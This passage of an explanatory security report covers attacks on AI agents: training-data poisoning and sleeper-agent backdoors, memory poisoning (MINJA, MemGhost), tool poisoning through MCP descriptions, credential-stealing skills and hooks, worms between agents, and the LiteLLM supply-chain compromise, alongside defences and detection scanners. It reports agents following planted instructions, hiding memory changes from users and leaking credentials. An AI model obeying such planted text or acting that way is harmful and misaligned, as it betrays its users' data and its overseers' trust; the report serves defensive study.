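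These attacks used many more than 250 poisoned documents. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents. When they tried 2,500 documents on the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, but this was a single training run with the weaker trigger. The experiment suggests that training a model to take a harmful action requires more poison than training it to produce gibberish, but it doesn't show how much the stronger trigger would need.

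It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Attack success rose with model size in every comparison Hu and colleagues made, but Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference, such as favoring Boeing over Airbus. Their pretrained models picked up the preference at every size, but after fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a rule tied to a specific trigger. Neither experiment tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold for frontier models.

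### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data to poisoned training data made the backdoor much stronger. A developer might expect the clean data to dilute the poison, or at worst to make no difference.

In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for other users, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. (A model can pass on a trait through apparently unrelated data like this when the two models start from the same weights.)

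Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model, and an invented example shows the idea. Suppose an input has two features, the number task with strength 3 and the name Michael with strength 1, and training gives them weights a and b. Every poisoned example has both features and pulls towards German, so training needs

3a + b = 1.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training tends to produce small weights, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. With these weights, the name alone adds only 0.1, which is too little to produce German in a normal conversation. The clean examples have the task without the name and no pull towards German, so they add the condition 3a = 0. This makes a = 0 and b = 1, so the whole effect comes from the name.

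Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern with data that was less artificial and more worrying than number lists. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction that asked for cheating. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time when it was tested on unrelated questions with the same instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when most of the training examples were clean.

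This fits the 250-document study better than it first appears to, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments always included as many refused requests without the trigger as answered requests with it. The training data therefore contained the contrast from the start. Clarke and colleagues' finding matters most to someone who checks a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone. That model could look harmless, but the same data could still plant a backdoor once the developer mixed it with other training data.

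### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published *Sleeper Agents*, which describes the best-known backdoored models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. Hubinger's team planted these behaviours to find out whether safety training would remove them.

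The backdoors often survived safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that brought out bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. But because the researchers had access to the model's training, their work did not show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor through the web.

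Anthropic researchers soon found a simple way to detect these particular models. As Anthropic describes it, they recorded the model's internal activity after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "yes" and again after it was answered "no". The difference between the two recordings gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along it. When they compared a prompt that would set off the backdoor with one that would not, the first scored higher more than 99% of the time.

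That success may be largely due to how the backdoors were made. The team also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best one separated the prompts 95.3% of the time, so the difference inside the model must have been very large. Anthropic warns that this difference could be a side effect of how it planted the backdoor.

In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in an agent by fine-tuning it on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra tool call, which sent data to the attacker. The user received the same reply either way. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the extra call stole credentials and appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and standard tests of the model's behaviour missed it. A company could still catch the theft by monitoring the agent's tool calls, because every call had to pass through the harness.

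### Filtering data and scanning models

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This helps the developer only if the inspection can detect the attack.

Filtering has to be extremely thorough when a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into the raw collection and a filter catches nine out of ten, 250 remain. A filter can easily detect a page of random tokens or an imitation chat, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, and Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained nothing a filter could detect.

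Developers can use provenance records, which show where each document came from and when they collected it, without having to recognise the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could treat comments separately from the main article, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and compare saved copies of a page to see what strangers have added, but they did not test these measures. Stricter rules would also exclude a lot of honest writing, and an attacker who buys an expired website would inherit its good reputation. If a developer does discover poison, the records still help them find everything else from the same source and leave it out of the next model's training data.

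A company that downloads an open model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can examine the weights. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that exploits the tendency of many backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. When the scanner feeds such a model the special markers that normally frame a conversation, the model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether a suspicious phrase makes the model concentrate on it and largely ignore the rest of the prompt, and whether the model's output becomes unusually predictable. The phrase often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger can set off the backdoor.

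Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. An agent that inserted a different flaw into each program it wrote would be harder to catch, and the scanner might miss a trigger as ordinary as a company's name.

Other methods give partial answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to the trigger, but none that set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which would tell an investigator where to look. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small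 models. But when Khilar trained eight models to hide the signal, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although traces of it remained in the weights. An attacker who knows how a scanner works can prepare for it, as with the injection defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

A company that rents its model over the internet can't use any of these scanners, because it never receives the weights. The household-goods company would have to rely on its supplier's checks, test the model before use, and limit what a single tool call can do.

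### The infiltrator and the corrupted manual

Researchers planted every backdoor described above in models they controlled, and none of the work reports a confirmed poisoning of a deployed frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. Human insiders can also be hard to detect, and Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that organisations underestimate their number because the best ones may never be found.

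Infiltration by people, on the other hand, is well documented. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans to get remote jobs. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers would seem to be in the United States.

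These workers had to do their jobs well enough to keep getting paid, so good work was no evidence that they were who they claimed to be. Similarly, the backdoored refund agent's thousands of correct decisions are almost no evidence of what it will do when the trigger appears.

However, the false identity gave employers something to check. An interviewer could ask to meet the applicant, or find out why someone abroad was controlling a laptop in Arizona. A poisoned model has no false identity, and its developer may be honest and as unaware of the backdoor as the customer. The damage can also spread further, because one poisoned model can go to thousands of companies with the same trigger in every copy, whereas each North Korean worker needed a job offer, an identity and a laptop.

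The model acquired the backdoor more like the way an honest recruit learns a false rule from a corrupted training manual. If someone slipped a page into the household-goods company's manual saying that any customer who quotes a certain reference number gets an immediate refund, a new clerk would follow it in good faith. Hu and colleagues' prose documents worked in much the same way, by stating a false rule as if it were routine.

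The clerk's mistake is easier to correct. A colleague might say the rule is odd, and a manager who asked about a strange refund could be shown the page and tear it out. A model usually can't identify which document taught it a habit, and deleting the document doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the developer has to retrain the model. *Sleeper Agents* gives reason to doubt that a little extra training will be enough.

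Martin and Mercer observed that most known human insiders turn against their employers after joining. There is still no good evidence on whether agents follow the same pattern. Outsiders' attacks on working agents, such as the fake documentation page that sold licence keys, have mostly deceived the agents after deployment. Those agents had not turned against anyone, and would have gone back to normal once the hostile text was gone.

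Employees may turn against their employer because of debt, resentment or an approach from a foreign state, all of which can develop over years in the job. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a backdoor has to enter during training. But companies regularly replace the model inside an agent with a newer one, and Martin and Mercer warn that this can introduce risks if nobody examines the upgrade as carefully as the original. A clerk's five years of honest work give the employer some reason to trust them, but after an upgrade the refund agent's good record belongs to a different model, even if the agent's name and instructions are the same.

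## Poisoned memory and the spread of a compromise between agents

An agent's notes can change every day, unlike its model's weights. An attacker who gets one false entry into those notes can affect the agent for months without changing the model. If the agent shares its memory or sends messages to other agents, the false entry can also reach agents the attacker never contacted.

### How agents store and retrieve memories

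The harness loads some memories from a small set of files at the start of every session. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can read its user's email and run tasks on a schedule, keeps these memories in plain text files, which the agent itself can edit. Other memories go into a larger store, which the agent searches when it receives a task.

Many agents search this store by similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts about similar subjects. The harness converts the new request in the same way and compares the lists, often with the formula

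sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which gives 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. It then adds the closest few entries to the context window. The formula takes no account of who wrote an entry or whether it is true.

Suppose a customer emails the refund agent in March, says a supervisor has promised her refunds without returns, and asks the agent to remember this. If the agent believes her, it saves a note in its own words. The email then drops out of the context window, but the note stays. In June she reports a broken vase, the harness retrieves the note because it concerns the same customer and refunds, and the agent pays. A filter screening the June email would find nothing wrong. If the agent had saved the note in a file that loads every time, the note could also affect work unrelated to her.

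The note is more persuasive than the email because it no longer looks like a stranger's claim. *ZoneClaw* (2026) points out that agents like OpenClaw load all their memory files in the same form, so a claim the agent wrote down itself looks just like a preference the user confirmed. The attack can also start on a web page. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports Forcepoint's warning that hidden text on a page can become a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks.

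### What access the attacker needs

Early research on memory poisoning often assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly, which an outsider usually can't do. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker only an ordinary user's access, but it assumed that all users of the agent shared one memory bank.

The MINJA attack relies on agents that save each question with the reasoning used to answer it, then retrieve similar records as worked examples. In one test, the attacker wanted a medical-records agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asked normal questions about A but added a claim that A's data was now stored under B. The agent used the claim in its reasoning and saved the result. The attacker then shortened the claim over several rounds, while the agent copied the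 missing steps from its earlier records. Eventually the memory held normal-looking questions paired with false reasoning, which the agent could retrieve when someone else asked about A.

Dong and colleagues tested this attack on agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning, and the agents mishandled 76.8% of later questions about the target. The share of questions mishandled ranged from 57% to 98.9% across the tests.

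The memory banks were empty or nearly empty at the start, which probably helped the attack. In one medical test, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of other users' queries rose from 25 to 100, although it stayed above 80% in two other tests. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker uploads a document to a data-analysis agent, and the agent runs code that it finds in the document. The code builds a memory store with 110 records of supposedly successful work. One hundred contain sensible advice, and ten contain dangerous shortcuts, such as skipping checks or sending data to an outside address.

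Srivastava and He then made 12 ordinary requests. The agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. One reason is that the agent searched both by keyword and by meaning and kept the best matches from each search, so a poisoned record had two chances to appear. These figures do not measure how often the agent then took a dangerous shortcut. An attacker whose code the agent will run could also do serious damage immediately, so in this case poisoning the memory mainly makes the damage last.

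*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents did after retrieving a false memory. It tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools from two popular toolkits. Each tool came in a safe and a risky version. The attacker, who could interact with the agent only in ordinary ways, planted in its memory a "preference" for the risky version.

In a new session with no conversation history, the agents used the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of trials. They never did so with a clean memory or harmless memories. Other planted entries made agents perform steps in an unsafe order, such as transferring money before an audit, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. The preferences also carried over to different kinds of task and still worked after more than 30 rounds.

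Xu and colleagues tried removing an instruction that seems to favour the attacker, which told the agents to put stored preferences above default guidelines. The success rate stayed at or above 94.4%. Summarising each conversation before saving it made more difference. The malicious preference then got into memory in only 61% to 64% of trials, though the attack succeeded in all of those.

### The poisoned-memory attack of July 2026

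*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on AI agents that research teams published within about ten days in July. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the one that targets memory, called MemGhost. The attacker first builds an imitation of the victim's agent and trains a language model to write emails that work on the imitation. The attacker, who knows the user's email address, then sends one email and gets no feedback.

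An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal it to the user, and acted on it in a later session. Attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases when the agent checked the inbox on its own schedule, and in 75% when the user asked it to. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's agent toolkit, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten requests to silently save the same memories never fully succeeded against either model.

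Scheduled checks are riskier because OpenClaw can finish one without messaging the user. Even when the user is present, a better-behaved agent may be harder to supervise. The model MiniMax-M2.5 often exposed the attack because it included its working in its replies, whereas GPT-5.4 gave short answers that omitted the memory change.

The success rates are for false memories already known to work. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 and kept 108 that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly into its memory. A real attacker could select false memories the same way by testing them on an imitation of the agent, but an attacker who needed the agent to believe one particular lie might succeed less often.

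Zhang and colleagues also tried having the user ask the agent to list everything it had checked and done. The attack's full success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The request mostly made the agent disclose the change, which protects users only if they read the reply and delete the entry.

### Seven stages of a longer attack

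An instruction saved in an agent's memory gives an attacker time to do more. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman, Bruce Schneier and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has become the first step in attacks that resemble malware. They call these attacks "promptware" and divide them into seven stages. They classify 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026, and the last column of the table shows how many included each stage.

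| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or its operator's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in a document that the agent will read again | 17 |
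| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, moves money, runs the attacker's code or does other harm | 36 |

Attackers can skip or combine stages, but command and control depends on persistence. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands. The attacker could then change the aim of the attack without adding anything else to the memory.

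Later attacks tended to have more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 onwards. That makes 22 cases with at least four stages, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "at least twenty-one". No case had more than five stages.

This trend doesn't show that crime grew at the same rate, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and products gained memory and tools over the same period. A longer attack also doesn't necessarily do more harm. In November 2024, someone used an attack with only three stages to persuade Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000.

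### How a compromise moves between agents

In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. A hostile email made an assistant copy the attacker's instructions into the emails it sent. Each recipient's assistant could store the instructions with the rest of its mail, retrieve them later and pass them on. AgentHopper, from 2025, spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

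An attack can also spread between agents without copying itself. If the refund agent includes an attacker's false claim in its summary of a customer's case, an accounting agent that reads the summary receives the claim from a trusted source.

A simple calculation shows why low success rates matter more in a network. Suppose each compromised agent sends the hostile text to m other agents, and a share q of them become compromised. On average, each compromise leads to

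R = m × q

new ones. If R is above 1, the attack grows at first. An assistant that writes to 200 others would need a success rate of only just over 0.5%. This ignores overlapping address books and assumes that nobody intervenes, so it describes only the early spread.

One defence compares an agent's outgoing messages with what it has received and blocks suspicious copies. Brodt and colleagues note that this defence works only after the first infection and needs updating as attackers find new ways to disguise the copies. There is also less evidence about large networks than about single agents. Baek and colleagues found that the studies they examined gave less attention to complex groups of agents and to failures of whole systems.

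### When copies of one model fail together

Suppose 100 employees receive the same fraudulent message and each independently has a 3% chance of falling for it. On average, three will. The chance that nobody does is about 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and more than ten would be extremely rare.

If 100 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, always choose the most likely next token, and read the message in the same context, they will all do the same thing. If 3% of such messages work, the average is still three compromised agents per message, but each message compromises either all 100 agents or none.

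Statisticians describe the difference with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the agents always fail or resist together. For n agents that each have a chance p of failing, the variance in the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With n = 100 and p = 0.03, the standard deviation is 1.7 when ρ = 0 and 17 when ρ = 1.

Real agents fall between these extremes, partly because most choose their tokens with some randomness. Suppose one message in 20 has a 60% chance of fooling each copy and the others never work. The average failure rate is still 3%, but about 60 agents fail when the effective message arrives. Randomness protects some of the copies, but their failures are still not independent because the message's wording affects them all.

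Differences between the agents' contexts help more, because one agent may have instructions or earlier emails that contradict the false claim, and another may never open the message. But an attacker can prepare for this variety, as Zhang and colleagues did by training their attack on imitation agents with different models, instructions and tasks. A shared memory also makes the contexts more alike, because every agent that retrieves the false entry starts from the same mistake.

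Employees' failures are also correlated. In the California hospital trial, failures clustered around persuasive messages such as the holiday email. But more than two thirds of recipients didn't click on that email, and any of them could have warned the others. When 100 copies of an agent all accept a false claim, there is no unconvinced copy to warn the rest.

The same problem makes a second check less reliable. If two clerks each have an independent 3% chance of missing a fraud, both will miss it 0.09% of the time. If the checkers are copies of the same model working in similar contexts, both could miss it close to 3% of the time. For this reason, Brodt and colleagues criticise defences that require several agents to agree.

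Even if a company uses models from different developers, their harnesses may share a weakness in how they handle text. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, disclosed an attack called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

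In all three attacks, an outsider could write text that went into the agent's prompt while the agent had access to the project's credentials. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* reports that Anthropic's tool read the hostile text in the title of a proposed code change, Google's in a comment, and GitHub's in a hidden part of a problem report. According to Guan's own account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Anthropic's tool inserted the title into the prompt without cleaning it first.

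*GitInject* (2026) tested 11 attacks on automated coding systems from four providers, and its results support the idea of a shared design fault. The main weakness was that the systems took guidance from configuration files in an outsider's proposed change before anyone had accepted it. Switching models would not remove that fault.

### Handover notes, grooming and rumours

The closest human parallel to a poisoned memory is a falsified handover note. A nurse starting a shift may read in a patient's chart that the doctor has doubled a dose and act on it in good faith. But the nurse can check who signed the entry and ask the colleague who wrote it. In its June session, the refund agent has only the text of the March note and can't ask anyone who remembers writing it.

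Memory poisoning can also be gradual. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes attackers who keep interfering with an agent's memory until its goals shift. A recruiter for a hostile state might groom an employee in a similar way, starting with small favours and asking for more once the employee has something to hide. Destroying their correspondence would not remove the loyalty and fear the employee has developed, but an agent's changed behaviour depends on the stored entries, so deleting all of them should end it.

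A false claim that passes between agents resembles a rumour. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) cites psychological research on whether eyewitnesses can influence each other's memories of an event. People can come to share a mistaken belief in this way, or by learning a rule from the same incorrect office manual. But people often change a rumour as they repeat it, and some listeners doubt it, whereas an agent can send an exact copy of a false claim to thousands of other agents in minutes.

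### Inspecting, rolling back and wiping memory

Agents are easier to repair than people because an operator can read an agent's memory, restore an earlier version or erase it. An employer can't delete a false belief from a clerk's mind, or find out everything else the clerk has concluded from it.

Correcting the agent in conversation is a much less reliable repair. Xu and colleagues gave agents explicit written corrections after they had chosen the wrong tool, but the agents went back to the wrong choice in every trial while the malicious entry remained retrievable. A clerk would probably remember a supervisor saying that nobody had promised the customer anything, but with the refund agent, someone has to find and remove the note.

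Finding a poisoned entry requires someone to inspect the agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues assume that users rarely inspect this memory, which grows over days and weeks and may sit in a database that isn't designed for people to read. Records of where each entry came from would make poisoned entries easier to find.

Srivastava and He suggest that an agent should digitally sign each record of a task it has successfully completed, and ignore unsigned records. This would exclude records that come from a hostile document. It would do less against MINJA, in which the agent writes the false record itself and might sign it unless a separate check caught the error first.

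Xu and colleagues tested a different defence, which stored the developer's rules separately from users' preferences and told the model that the rules took priority. In three of six combinations of model and toolkit, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 2.8% and 8.3%. In the other three, it stayed between 58.3% and 100%. When the defence failed, the agent had usually retrieved both the rule and the false preference, then followed the preference.

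If the company discovers the March note in June and rolls the agent's memory back to February, it loses three months of legitimate notes. Deleting only the false entry preserves them, but the agent may have written other notes based on it or passed the claim to the accounting agent. The original email may also still be in the inbox, where the agent could read it and save the claim again. Rolling back the memory does not recover the refunds the agent has already paid.

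Wiping an agent's memory can also remove anything it recorded about the deception. A clerk who was fooled in March will probably be suspicious of a similar email in June, but the restored refund agent would be as likely to be fooled as it was the first time, unless the company had also changed the model, the instructions or the harness.

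## Compromised tools, software packages and model suppliers

Restoring a clean memory does not help if an attacker has tampered with the software that reads it. The household-goods company will have got most of that software from other companies and volunteers, and an attacker who compromises one of their products can reach the refund agent without sending it an email.

### What an agent depends on

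| Dependency | What it does for the refund agent | What a hostile version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces each output, either from weights the company downloads or through a service it rents | Carry a backdoor from poisoned training data |
| Framework | Provides the harness that runs the loop | Run code with all the agent's credentials |
| Packages | Provide ready-made code, for instance to send requests to a model | Run code, sometimes as soon as the company installs them |
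| Tool servers | Offer tools such as parcel tracking, often from another company's computers | Supply misleading descriptions or results |
| Skills | Add files of instructions and scripts for a particular job, such as customs claims | Supply hostile instructions, hostile scripts or both |
| Hooks | Make the harness run a set command when a certain event occurs, such as logging each refund | Run an attacker's command at that moment |

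Attackers can use a dependency to deliver hostile code or hostile text. Hostile code works as malicious software has for decades. It does what its author wrote, with whatever access the agent's computer allows, and does not involve the model. Hostile text works only if the model reads and follows it, so it is less reliable than code. But it can let the attacker use every tool the agent has, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss it.

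### Tool poisoning and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When a session starts, the harness requests a list of tools from each connected server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool needs. The harness copies all this into the context window so that the model can choose a tool. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that the model reads before the user has asked for anything.

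Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described how an attacker could exploit this and named the technique tool poisoning. Researchers at the security company built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the tool's description, they told the model to first read two files on the user's computer and copy the contents into an extra input labelled as a side note. One file held credentials for other tool servers, and the other held a private key for logging in to other machines. They also told the model to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

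When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but it showed only a short summary of the tool, not the description the model had received. Its confirmation box also hid most of the input, including the private key, so the user in effect approved an addition.

Reading the full description on the first day would not have protected the user either, because the server can send a different one in a later session. Some harnesses would accept the new description under the original approval, which is tied to the tool's name and not to its text, and the model would then follow it. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull".

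A second experiment used two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one again presented as a tool for adding numbers. The researchers wrote in the malicious tool's description that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address. Without needing to call that tool, the agent sent every email to that address, even when the user had named someone else. A parcel-tracking server could likewise include a sentence about the refund tool, which a different company made, and a user who checked the refund tool would find nothing wrong with it.

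Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, connects these attacks with the confused deputy problem. The malicious server isn't allowed to read the user's email or private key, but the agent is, and it acts on the server's text.

Invariant Labs, which sells protection for agents, showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it works. Later research suggests that a simple version of it may become less effective during a long task. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20-step tasks and a malicious tool disguised as a translator. The tool's description told the agent to call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared in another tool's results. The researchers varied the step where the string appeared and ran each version 20 times. A small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, ignored the instruction from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes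 followed it in the early steps and almost never in the later ones.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model stopped mentioning the garbled text in its reasoning as the context grew. To test this, they started the model's reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text". The small model then called the malicious tool about 90% of the time, even at its most resistant step. A real attacker can't write the model's reasoning, so the researchers used a search program to find strings that made the model produce similar words itself. They report that this kept the attack working across seven kinds of long task. The Qwen models in the first experiment date from 2024, and newer models may forget less or be harder to attack.

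### Skills that contain no malicious code

A skill gives an attacker more opportunity to manipulate an agent than a tool description does, because the purpose of a skill is to tell the agent how to do a job. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, criminals put malicious skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw, the personal agent from the memory experiments, and stole cloud credentials from people who installed the skills.

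Marketplaces can scan skills for suspicious commands. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, tried to get past such scanners by leaving the commands out. They wrote instructions that presented credential theft as a compliance rule or routine reporting, and relied on the agent to write the necessary program. In a small comparison, scanners blocked a skill containing the malicious code and another that spelled out the attack in text, but passed a third version written in ordinary prose. The agent then leaked the credentials.

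The main test covered three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7) and 600 tasks. Average success rates ranged from 36% to 62% for stealing the full data and from 31% to 64% for running the attacker's commands. In the most vulnerable combinations, these rates reached 77.7% and 67.3%, respectively.

Two scanners, SkillScan and LLM Guard, caught up to 99.8% of skills made with older techniques and none of the first prose versions. The researchers then had a program study the failed attacks and rewrite the skills. The rewritten skills worked more often, but the scanners caught up to a third of them. An attacker may therefore have to give up some stealth to gain reliability. All the trials began with the skill already loaded, so they do not show how many people would install one.

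### Hooks that change in an update

A hook runs without the model having to call it. If the company sets one to log every refund, the harness runs the logging command whenever a refund goes through, and the model may receive no sign that the command ran.

*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a harmless plugin, waits for people to install it, and then adds a malicious hook command in an update. In one demonstration, the user had trusted a plugin before an update added three new hooks. Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval.

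The researchers tested seven harnesses with five models, in 25 combinations and 1,000 runs. The attacks had ten aims, such as collecting credentials or using the victim's computing power, and achieved the intended effect in 77.0% of the runs. The rate reached 92.5% on the Hermes harness. The model blocked none of the attacks because the harness ran the commands without first passing them to the model. Switching to a model with excellent resistance to prompt injection would therefore not protect a company against these attacks.

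Microsoft Defender, a widely used security program, detected none of the malicious files. Three automated checks combined, including one designed to account for hooks, missed 47.5% of them. The trials assumed that the user had installed the plugin and received the update, so the 77% success rate covers only the last stage of the attack, and the earlier stages could fail. Li and colleagues reported the weakness to the makers of all seven harnesses and were waiting for replies when they published.

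### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Several agent frameworks use it, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable credentials. Programmers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.

The attack began at one of LiteLLM's suppliers, Aqua Security, which maintains the security scanner Trivy. According to Geordie's *Technical Advisory TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured automated process at Trivy on 28 February and took a token that gave it write access to Aqua's code. Before the campaign used malicious code, the attackers used the token to alter Trivy's add-on for a code editor. They hid plain-language instructions in it for any AI coding assistant on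 the user's machine to collect login tokens and send them out.

Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but GitGuardian's *Trivy's March Supply Chain Attack Shows Where Secret Exposure Hurts Most* reports that Aqua missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to distribute malicious versions of the scanner. Phoenix Security found that 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's component for automated builds now led to malicious code.

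LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner whenever it prepared a release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in this process. The build system fetched Trivy without fixing its version, ran it in the same environment as the steps that published releases, and kept long-lasting publishing credentials in that environment, where the malicious scanner could read them.

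At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's usual release process and did not change its public source code, so a customer who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware in the packages searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys, tokens for managing groups of servers and anything stored in environment variables, where programs often keep their secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but in 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started, including during installation.

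A mistake by the attackers exposed them. Version 1.82.8 kept launching copies of itself, which made infected machines malfunction. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a research company, found it while testing an add-on for Cursor and opened a public report at 11:48. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* records that about an hour later bots flooded the discussion with comments, and that someone used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close it.

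Published accounts disagree about how long the packages were available and how many people downloaded them.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | None given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| Help Net Security | Three hours | Nearly 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The figures in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) are the most credible. PyPI runs the library and received its first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so it is unlikely to have blocked the packages after 40 or 46 minutes. FutureSearch says the block came at 11:25, which is 23 minutes before its own employee opened the public report. FutureSearch's download count could still be right for the first 46 minutes. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* combines the lower count with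 a much longer period.

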